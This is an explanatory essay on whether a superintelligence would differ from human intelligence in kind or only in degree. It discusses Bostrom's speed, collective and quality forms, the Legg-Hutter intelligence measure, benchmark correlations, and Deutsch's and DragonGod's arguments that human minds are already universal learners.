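# Whether superintelligence would differ from human intelligence in kind or only in degree, and what that means for takeoff

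## What it means for superintelligence to differ in degree or in kind

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers often use animals to illustrate the gap, saying that a superintelligence would stand as far above humans as humans stand above ants. The comparison suggests a difference in both degree and kind. An ant colony would not work out the distance to the Moon even if it had a billion years to try, and if the comparison holds, a superintelligence could do some things that humans could not do however long they had.

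On one view, humans differ in kind from chimpanzees, but a superintelligence would differ from humans only in degree. It would do what humans can already do in principle, only better and faster. In *Are Human Brains Universal?*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author DragonGod (2022) doubts this view.

DragonGod distinguishes a mind's power from its efficiency. Power is the class of real-world problems that the mind can learn to solve in some finite time, and efficiency is how quickly and with how few resources it solves them. The distinction comes from the theory of computation. A finite-state automaton, which has a fixed amount of memory, cannot solve certain problems however long it runs. A Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape to write on, can solve some of them. A faster Turing machine solves the same problems sooner but cannot solve any new ones. DragonGod suspects that human brains,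 unlike chimpanzee brains, are already "universal", meaning roughly that they can eventually learn any useful domain that another agent can learn.

Several conditions narrow the claim. It concerns human civilisation as a whole, so it does not matter that no single scientist could do everything. Humanity has the expected lifetime of the universe to succeed, but it cannot count answers it gets by first building a human-level AI and asking it. Only useful things count. Chimpanzee society, if its intelligence stays about where it is, will never build a heavier-than-air aircraft or launch a rocket, and DragonGod can think of nothing comparable that a superintelligence could do and humans never could.

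DragonGod presents this as an intuition, without rigorously defining universality. DragonGod also suggests that an AI might run many lines of thought at once inside a single mind, and so avoid what people lose when they put their thoughts into words for one another. Such a mind might handle abstractions that a brain with one line of thought could not manage with any reasonable amount of computing, and DragonGod concedes that a big enough difference of this sort could count as qualitative.

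### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI about as capable as the median human across most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already outperform people in many respects and lack only generality.

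In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligences as intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains. A chess program meets neither definition because it is good only at chess.

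Good and Bostrom both compare the machine with individual people. Genewein and colleagues use a much higher standard. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The choice of comparison matters because a machine could outclass every living person and still produce nothing that a large research field would not have produced within a decade, which would be a difference of degree. None of these definitions settles whether there is also a difference in kind, because a system could meet any of them through speed and numbers alone.

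The comparison uses humans as of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would otherwise keep raising the standard for "better than humans". In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the work. DragonGod's ban on building human-level AI rules out the same case.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its speed is how long the transition takes, and its smoothness is whether capability rises steadily or in jumps. For Bostrom, takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The machine later matches all of humanity combined, and takeoff ends when it reaches what he calls strong superintelligence, far beyond that level. He fixes both human baselines at about their 2014 level. A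 slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Because his endpoint is beyond the plain definition of superintelligence, two people using different endpoints can report different durations for the same events. When takeoff begins is a separate question from how fast it is, so someone can expect it to start late and still be very fast.

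Whether superintelligence differs from human intelligence in degree or in kind matters for takeoff. An AI that differs only in degree, by being faster and more numerous than humans, may still face the delays that an enormous crowd of fast humans would face, such as the time experiments take to run. An AI that can do or understand things no human can might find ways around those delays, but a human or an AI would first have to discover how to build it.

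### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom considered his own general definition too vague to reason with, and divided superintelligence into three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

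A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Firms, academic fields and countries are ordinary collective intelligences. To illustrate a collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. The standard is relative to the present. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so modern humanity might already come close to qualifying by a Pleistocene standard.

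Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and "vastly qualitatively smarter". People have this form in mind when they say that humans would be like ants beside a superintelligence. Bostrom admits that it is the least clear form, since nobody has any experience of intelligence above the top of the human range, so he reasons from animal and human minds. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, so the human advantage must come partly from how the brain is organised. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, although their minds otherwise work normally, which suggests that some talents need dedicated circuitry. There could then be talents that no human has ever had. On his account, a mind with no more computing power than a human brain would be superintelligent if it had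 a new talent worth as much as complex language.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares improvements in speed, numbers and quality to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. The guide expresses uncertainty about whether numbers should be a separate category. A single fast mind could do a crowd's tasks one after another without having to communicate, so it should do at least as well as a comparable crowd. Crowds do bring varied knowledge and approaches, but one fast system could vary its approach too. If so, the important distinction is between quality and the other two. On the view that superintelligence differs from human intelligence only in degree, enough speed and numbers would eventually make up for any shortfall in quality.

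### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, the problems it can solve as it stands, from its indirect reach, the problems it can solve by first creating some other kind of intelligence. He concludes that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that humans eventually manage to build some form of superintelligence. However, any superintelligence could produce the other forms much sooner than humans could produce even one.

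Direct reach is harder to rank. Other things being equal, speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, and numbers help with work that people can divide up or that calls for many perspectives. Bostrom thinks quality is "in some vague sense" the most capable form. He has in mind problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can solve and check one part before having the rest. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hacks could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone. Some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs may be like this. He speculates that philosophy has moved so slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it.

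If indirect reach counts, humans can do anything a superintelligence can, because they can build one, and the only difference is how long it takes. The question of whether they differ in kind therefore has to be about direct reach, which is why DragonGod and Genewein et al. both exclude what humans could do by building a superintelligence.

Equal indirect reach also requires that a merely fast mind be able to produce a better one. That is plausible for a fast human, who might do it by trial and error without ever understanding the result, but much less plausible for other animals.

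### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) made a distinction similar to the one between speed and quality. He called a human-equivalent mind running faster "weak superhumanity" and something beyond that, which he found hard to describe, "strong superhumanity". To illustrate the difference, he had readers imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

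Vinge clearly expects the answer to be no. Anders Sandberg gave the same answer in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), a mailing-list reply to Bostrom, who had asked whether a human or dog brain would become a superintelligence if sped up enough. Sandberg replied that a faster mind solves more problems in a given period but gets no better at finding good solutions, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

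Vinge uses the example to show that speeding up a mind lets it do more of what it can already do, without widening the range of things it can do. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would lead to better guesses about the future.

The intuition about the dog is hard to resist, but applying it to humans takes a further argument, because the example doesn't show which other minds share the dog's limits. DragonGod could accept the intuition and still hold that humans have crossed a line that dogs have not. Vinge himself allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. A dog cannot do that rewiring, but humans might be able to rewire themselves or a machine. If so, a thousand years of fast human thought could produce results that a thousand years of fast dog thought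 never would. Bostrom's claim about equal indirect reach depends on this assumption.

### Three claims inside "a qualitative gap"

Part of the trouble is the word "qualitative". Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, used it for better architectures and learning algorithms, as opposed to faster processing and larger memory. Architectures and algorithms determine how a mind works, but changing them need not change what it can eventually do. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods and produce the same order, even if one takes much longer. Someone who sees only a difference of degree can therefore accept that an AI would work very differently from a human mind. The dispute is over what the AI could achieve or grasp, and "a qualitative gap" can mean three separate claims about that.

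There is a **gap in principle** if a superintelligence could do something that no human or group of humans could do, even with unlimited time, paper and tools. Humans have proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, and no pack of dogs ever will. A comparable gap between superintelligence and humans would be a working technology that civilisation would never arrive at even if it lasted forever. DragonGod denies that any useful thing falls into this category. This claim is slightly stronger than denying a gap in principle, because DragonGod gives humans only the lifetime of the universe. A useful result that would take humans longer than that, but not forever, would refute the claim without being a gap in principle.

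**A gap in practice** exists when humans could do a task given unlimited time, but not in any realistic time or with any realistic number of people. For example, a person with a pencil would need more than 300,000 years to do a trillion long multiplications at ten seconds each. If each multiplication uses the answer to the one before, extra people would not speed this up. An ordinary computer would finish in under an hour. A speed superintelligence would have a similar lead over humanity if the steps were pieces of reasoning that no existing tool can carry out.

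There is a **gap in understanding** if some idea is beyond every human's grasp, however well it is explained. Suppose a superintelligence proves a theorem and writes the proof so that a simple program can check each line. Mathematicians confirm the theorem and use it, but even after the superintelligence tutors the best of them for decades, none of them sees why it is true. They would be a little like a person with amusia who learns to read a score and can correctly name the next note, but never hears a tune.

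One can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another. DragonGod rejects a gap in principle but accepts one in practice, expecting that an AI could finish in reasonable time work that would take human mathematicians and scientists centuries. Someone else might reject a gap in principle but accept one in understanding, because people can produce results they do not understand. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without any notion of a gene. Given unlimited time, a civilisation might stumble on everything a superintelligence could make and still miss the ideas behind it. A third position accepts a gap in practice but denies one in understanding, because following a discovery is much easier than making it. Calculus took many centuries to develop, but students now learn it in a year, and people might likewise be able to follow every discovery a superintelligence makes.

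A gap in principle without a gap in understanding is harder to defend. If humans could grasp an idea once they had a good explanation, people with unlimited time and paper could find that explanation by writing out every possible text in order of length, provided they could recognise it among the nonsense. Anyone who holds this view must say why people would fail to recognise it, or must have in mind feats other than ideas, such as reacting to a million events at the same moment.

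Bostrom's account of quality superintelligence draws on all three claims. He describes a gap in practice when he writes of problems beyond the direct reach of the other forms of superintelligence "for all practical purposes". He thinks some problems would likely defeat any collective of unenhanced humans, however large, which comes close to a gap in principle. He also suggests that some of these problems may need ideas too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use effectively, which at its strongest would be a gap in understanding. The reading-group guide gives the mildest version, describing quality superintelligence as doing what humans "just can't in practice".

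On that reading, Bostrom and DragonGod could both be right about what humans might eventually achieve, but they would still disagree about how far superintelligence would exceed humans. Bostrom's quality superintelligence is at least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins. DragonGod concludes that the advantages an AI could have, though large, do not add up to a gap as wide as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Deciding between them would require a way to compare the gap between AI and humans with the gap between humans and other animals.

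## Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale

Two things differ only in degree when both have some quantity and one has more of it. Rooms differ in degree of warmth because every room has a temperature. If intelligence is not a quantity like that, it is unclear what it would mean for superintelligence to differ from human intelligence only in degree.

### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define a single measure of intelligence for any agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. They surveyed definitions from psychology and AI research and took the common core to be an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, it returns a new observation and a reward, a number showing how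 well things are going. For example, a chess game is an environment that gives a reward for winning.

An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here Υ is the score, π is the agent and μ is one environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results.

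There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. A sensible person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a very low score because it earns little reward outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

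This definition makes intelligence a continuum, because every agent gets a single number between 0 and 1, whatever it is made of. No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. It updates those probabilities after each observation, considers all the ways the future might go, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute *K* in general, so real systems can only approximate it.

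Even if everyone accepted this score, it would not show that minds differ only in degree. Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A superintelligence that could do things in very complicated environments that no human could ever do might still score nearly the same as a human. The score also leaves out thinking time, because the agent and the environment take turns. Speeding up a mind a million times raises its score only if the extra thinking changes what it does.

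### How *From AGI to ASI* uses the score

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place AGI, superintelligence and AIXI in ascending order on this continuum. They do not score any of them, and they say they do not use the measure literally. Using it this way lets them leave the thresholds vague, since their argument needs only a large difference between AGI and superintelligence. It also gives them a well-studied upper limit.

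They caution that although the score would rise smoothly with computing power if the algorithms were ideal, a real system may be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, and may improve just as unevenly. They add that AIXI has the best average score over all computable environments without being the best in each one. A more specialised system, such as a large language model, might beat it on a particular set of tests, even if AIXI had learned from the same data. AIXI is certain to win only as the tests broaden towards all computable environments.

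Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. The average could be limited to tasks that humans care about now or might care about later. However, a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and someone would still have to decide how much weight each task gets.

### How the weights can reverse a ranking

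The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the weights in the Legg-Hutter score do too. This matters little for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because a fixed-length translator can convert programs between languages, which limits the change to at most a constant. But each additional bit of complexity halves a weight in the score, so even a small constant can change which agent scores higher.

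Suppose that there are only three tasks. One language describes them in 1, 2 and 3 bits, and another describes the same tasks in 3, 2 and 1 bits. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) Agents A and B earn the rewards shown here:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score, first language | Score, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, first language | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | | |
| Weight, second language | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | | |
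| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Agent A is more intelligent when measured in the first language and agent B when measured in the second, although neither agent has changed and no description has changed in length by more than two bits.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some language puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Other languages put AIXI's score close to the minimum. These languages give enormous weight to a world that punishes an agent forever if it departs from the favoured behaviour. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective".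 They know of no satisfactory way to say which languages are natural, which makes it hard to dismiss these ones as contrived.

An agent C that earns 0.95, 0.7 and 0.95 does better than A and B on every task, so it comes first whatever the weights are. This relation, called dominance, allows some comparisons without a common scale. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, because for any two agents that behave differently there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other. Dominance is therefore useful only for a narrower set of tasks. Definitions of superintelligence that refer to "virtually all" the domains that interest humans narrow the set in this way, and the word "virtually" allows a few exceptions.

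### Strange intelligence

People have doubted for years that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. In 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no clear meaning. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet complained that his field wavered between defining intelligence as skill at particular tasks and defining it as the ability to adapt to new ones.

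In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but reach the opposite conclusion. Turning that capacity into one number would require listing the kinds of goals and environments, deciding how much each matters and choosing a way to combine the results. They argue that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure. Recognising objects in a cluttered room and responding to emotional cues both take intelligence, but they see no fact that settles how much either should count relative to solving verbal puzzles.

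Using humans as the standard does not solve the problem, in their view, because human abilities are also uneven. People learn languages easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions and can hold very little in working memory. Every human would fail some tests of what dolphins do well.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks like a human and "strange" to the extent that it does not. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence people have yet met. It can be superhuman in one area and subhuman in another, and can combine striking insight with absurd mistakes in the same area. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. Against critics who take such errors as proof that these systems understand nothing, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments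 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score does not show that an AI has broad abilities.

They also predict that AI will keep some weaknesses relative to humans as long as the two have different architectures, and they propose dropping the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. The lack of a single scale is not enough to support the prediction, since agent C is better than A and B at everything even though nobody has agreed on the weights. Whether an AI could be like agent C on the tasks people care about depends on what engineers manage to build.

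### What benchmark scores show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a single number loses much information only if different abilities are weakly correlated. Among AI models, the correlations are strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical in psychological tests of people.

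This is good evidence that one number can summarise how current models compare on the usual tests. Some of the agreement may come from the mix of models, since larger and newer ones tend to be better at everything, much as a sample of children and adults would show a strong common factor. That explanation works less well for *One Capability or Many?* (2026), in which the first component explained 79.4% of the variation among frontier models alone.

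The results also depend on which tests and models are chosen. The ADeLe Team, whose evaluation method rates tasks and models on 18 abilities, points out that an ability all the models share, or all lack, explains none of the differences between them, so the statistics cannot detect it. If no model in a sample could learn from experience over several months, a single factor might fit the scores almost perfectly without revealing that weakness. The team reports that its 18 abilities predict success on new tasks better than a single dimension does.

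A scale that works among AI models may not extend to people. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a common factor appears among humans because human brains are broadly alike, and that the same is true of language models. The human and AI factors correlate poorly. Many people find abstract visual puzzles easy but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single scale has the least support when it is used to compare people with AI models, as any claim about superintelligence must.

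### Order without distance

Lewis's main point is that even an order everyone agreed on would not show how far apart things are. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but equal gains in benchmark scores need not reflect equal gains in ability. Getting the last 5% of a test right might take a small improvement or an enormous one.

Lewis's example is the time horizon, the AI evaluation group METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings, a modest step after many earlier ones. Both scales rank the models in the same order,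 and Lewis sees no measurement that reveals which scale shows the true distances between them. Progress can therefore look steady or explosive depending on which scale is plotted.

### Which gaps can be stated without a scale

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no. They argue that superintelligence is no less of a concern, because animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees. An AI could likewise far outclass humans despite having weaknesses and bottlenecks.

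The reply succeeds against the claim that the lack of a scale rules out superintelligence, because one species can prevail over another by being better at what decides the outcome, even if it is worse at other things. But the reply shows only that such a gap is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one "could" open up, and they give no way to tell how large it would be.

All three possible meanings of "a qualitative gap" can still be stated, because each concerns particular tasks or ideas. A gap in principle exists if a superintelligence could eventually do something that humanity never could. DragonGod's denial that this is true of anything useful therefore makes sense without a measure of intelligence. There could also be gaps in both directions, with each side able to do something the other never could.

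A gap in practice has to be measured by the time and the number of people a task would take, both of which have proper units. The gap will differ from task to task, so an AI might be ten thousand years ahead of humanity in one branch of mathematics and a week ahead in another. With a gap in understanding, the difficulty is testing whether someone has really grasped an idea, and a scale of intelligence would not help with that.

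Claims about the overall size of the gap are harder to defend. Bostrom and DragonGod would have to agree on which tasks count, and by how much, before they could settle whether a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above other animals. Different weights could reverse the answer.

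## The argument that humans can already learn anything learnable

The best-known argument that no gap in principle separates human intelligence from superintelligence comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, when a "computer" was still a person who did calculations, the mathematician Alan Turing described how such a person works. The person looks at a few symbols on squared paper, keeps track of the stage of the work, writes or erases a symbol, and moves to a nearby square. Turing showed that a very simple machine could do the same, and that one such machine could imitate any other if it had the other's instructions on its tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper can imitate this universal machine.

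The argument applies this result to minds:

1. Whatever a machine does is a computation.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
3. Understanding something, and explaining it, are computations.
4. Therefore humans can work out and understand anything that a superintelligent machine can.

The first premise is safe for an AI that runs on a digital computer, because such a machine only computes. The second holds if other people can take over when someone dies and can catch one another's mistakes. The third is more open to dispute. Rapaport, in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that any part of cognition is uncomputable, although such proofs exist for other problems, like deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The lack of a proof for cognition only weakly supports the premise. Still, anyone who expects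 a superintelligent AI to understand things humans cannot has already accepted that computation can produce understanding in a machine.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker than the premises. The premises show that a person could carry out the computations by which a superintelligence understands something, but not that the person would then understand it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

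The argument's best-known defender is the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If brains lack something that more speed or memory couldn't supply, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

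The second half of Deutsch's reply works only if humans have already crossed a line that chimpanzees have not, which is the point in dispute. Chimpanzees cannot follow quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural, because it has an explanation and other minds understand it. Rees could say the same of a theory that humans cannot follow but some cleverer species can.

Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) gives a shorter version of the argument. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. By AGI, Deutsch means an artificial person who creates explanations by guessing and criticising, as he believes all thinkers must. He concludes that humans need not fear becoming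 like insects compared with an AGI.

One objection is that another species could have special brain hardware, which humans lack, for understanding certain ideas. David Deutsch answered this when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in the episode *David Deutsch*. He argued that a brain region for mathematical insight, or for love, would still exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the same signals could do the same job. A person born without the region could have the device fitted and gain the ability. This may well be true, but the person would gain the ability from an implant rather than from an explanation. If humans needed new hardware to grasp an idea, a gap in understanding would exist between the superintelligence and humans as they are now.

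Deutsch admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his view that every interesting problem is soluble. He holds it because he thinks every proposed limit is a bad explanation, since its proponents don't explain why the limit exists. Mathematics has proven limits, but he argues that these would not stop anyone from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained a function that no procedure could compute, physicists could write the function as *f*(*x*) and understand the law even though they couldn't predict some of the function's values. By the first premise, a superintelligent machine could not compute those values either.

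This argument does not imply that humans already know much. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker, a psychologist, objected that a universal machine on its own cannot drive a car or change a baby. Deutsch agreed and said that such a machine mainly lacks knowledge. Someone can program it to speak any language, but it starts with almost nothing built in. Deutsch also denies that universality makes people reliable. In a more recent interview, Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, he described humans as general-purpose explanation machines and said that for this reason there is no limit to the size of their errors.

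According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch regards choosing one's own motivations as the main part of human thinking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. On his theory, such a system would be a universal explainer like any human, and it could not later become a higher kind of mind because none exists.

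### Universal learners and general intelligence as all or nothing

DragonGod makes a similar claim about learning, arguing that brains became universal learners somewhere between honeybees and humans, as shown by our use of complex language, mathematics and abstraction. Some concepts are too big for a person's working memory, but people can work around that limit with paper or a laptop. DragonGod suspects that a concept no human could ever grasp is one that no agent could grasp, and that there is no higher level beyond universality. This is a weaker claim about humans than Deutsch's, because a student can learn calculus without being able to invent it.

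In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. He models it on Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Turing-complete systems can imitate every other computing system, which even systems that fall just short cannot do.

Ruthenis argues that humans have the corresponding property in thought because they can model any mathematical object and then bundle many objects into a new one. For example, people can treat thousands of traders as a market, or a long series of chess moves as a strategy. The new object follows different rules from its parts, and people learn those rules too. Ruthenis concludes that if everything in the universe can be described as a mathematical object, people can comprehend any system, using pen and paper for the parts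 that do not fit in their heads.

Ruthenis thinks general intelligence also includes the ability to plan with a new concept straight away. Suppose someone has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. They will win easily. They can see that the centre square is a good one without practising, even in their imagination. Ruthenis thinks an animal would have to learn this by trial and error, because its planning machinery cannot use a concept it was not built or trained for.

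Ruthenis sees no qualitative step above humans, but wrote the essay as a warning about AI. Minds that share the general ability can differ in how much computing power it gets, how often they use it and how easily instinct overrides it. Ruthenis expects an AI with large advantages in these respects to outclass humanity.

### Carrying out a program without understanding it

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a closed room who answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers are excellent, but the person does not understand them. The same objection applies to the argument from computation, because a person could carry out every step of a program without understanding its output.

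Suppose a superintelligence is a language model that needs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. (A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token needs about that many, because it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter.) A person doing one operation per second without a break would need about 32,000 years to produce one token, and about 32 million years to produce an answer of a thousand tokens, which is a page or two of text.

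Suppose the finished page is a proof of a deep theorem. The person has carried out every step of the superintelligence's thinking, but each step was arithmetic, such as multiplying 0.31 by 2.07. They would learn more about the theorem from reading the page than they did from the arithmetic that produced it.

The person has built the superintelligence out of paper and asked it a question. DragonGod rules out answers that humanity gets by building an AI, and Bostrom would count this answer as part of humanity's indirect reach. Turing's result therefore establishes that humans can get an answer by making something else that finds it, and hardly anyone disputes that.

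A common reply to Searle is that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the person does not. That could be right, but it would not show that the person can understand the theorem. The understanding would be somewhere in the 32-million-year calculation, in which the person would play much the same part as a neuron in a brain.

Ruthenis's point about bundling is a better reply. People rarely understand anything by executing it step by step. A programmer understands a sorting program without tracing every comparison, and a superintelligence could likewise explain its theorem through a few high-level ideas, so the person would not need to carry out the trillion operations. But this reply works only if humans can form whatever high-level ideas the explanation needs, and Turing's work does not show that they can.

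The example also shows that the argument has no bearing on a gap in practice, because universality implies nothing about speed. People could split up much of the arithmetic within each token. If a million people did this perfectly, with no mistakes or delays in passing numbers around, they would need about 12 days per token and 32 years for the page. An AI company's computers would produce the page in about a minute.

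Deutsch answers that people will speed up their own thinking with the same technology that makes AIs fast. This is a forecast about engineering that could be wrong even if his claim about universality is correct. Patel did not accept that anyone could increase the brain's speed and memory so easily.

### Every real mind has a finite memory

Nothing physical has a Turing machine's unlimited tape, so a human brain, a chimpanzee's brain and any AI are all finite machines. DragonGod's comparison between Turing machines and finite-state automata therefore cannot describe a literal difference between humans and chimpanzees.

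Deutsch accepts this but thinks it barely weakens his argument. A laptop also has finite memory and will eventually break down, but for most purposes it behaves like a universal machine. He told Patel that nobody can make sense of computation without distinguishing limits of time and memory from limits on which computations a machine can do at all. When people run out of memory, they can add paper or disks.

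Critics reply that a limit on how much a mind can hold at once can amount to a limit on the quality of its thinking. A reader can store a long argument on paper but still think about only a few parts of it at a time. If seeing why a theorem is true required holding a thousand facts in mind at once, written records could not replace a larger working memory. The earlier definition of a gap in principle allows humans unlimited paper, so finite memory alone does not create such a gap. It does make understanding harder, because understanding depends on how much a mind can consider together.

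### An ant may have universal hardware too

Turing-completeness is surprisingly easy to achieve. Engineers have designed working computers that use a single type of instruction. Rule 110, a row of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule about their neighbours, can in principle carry out any computation. An ant's nervous system might also be complex enough, given external memory. If universal hardware were enough for understanding, ants could understand whatever humans can.

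The claim about humans must therefore be about the mind's software. DragonGod answers that people can learn to carry out universal computation, and even invented it, whereas nobody can teach it to an ant. Deutsch also puts the difference in the software. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron.

The mathematics of universal machines gives much less support to the claim once it is about software. In the discussion with Pinker, Deutsch mentioned that his washing machine contains a universal computer, because manufacturers find it cheaper to program a general chip than to build a special circuit. That chip could run a chess program if someone installed one, but its washing program will never learn chess. To show that humans can learn anything, Deutsch would have to show that the program already running in human brains can write every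 other program it might need.

Ruthenis concedes part of this in a footnote, writing that humans have the full general-intelligence algorithm but that it lacks "write-access" to certain regions of their minds. A mind that cannot rewrite parts of itself might be unable to form certain ideas, which philosophers call cognitive closure.

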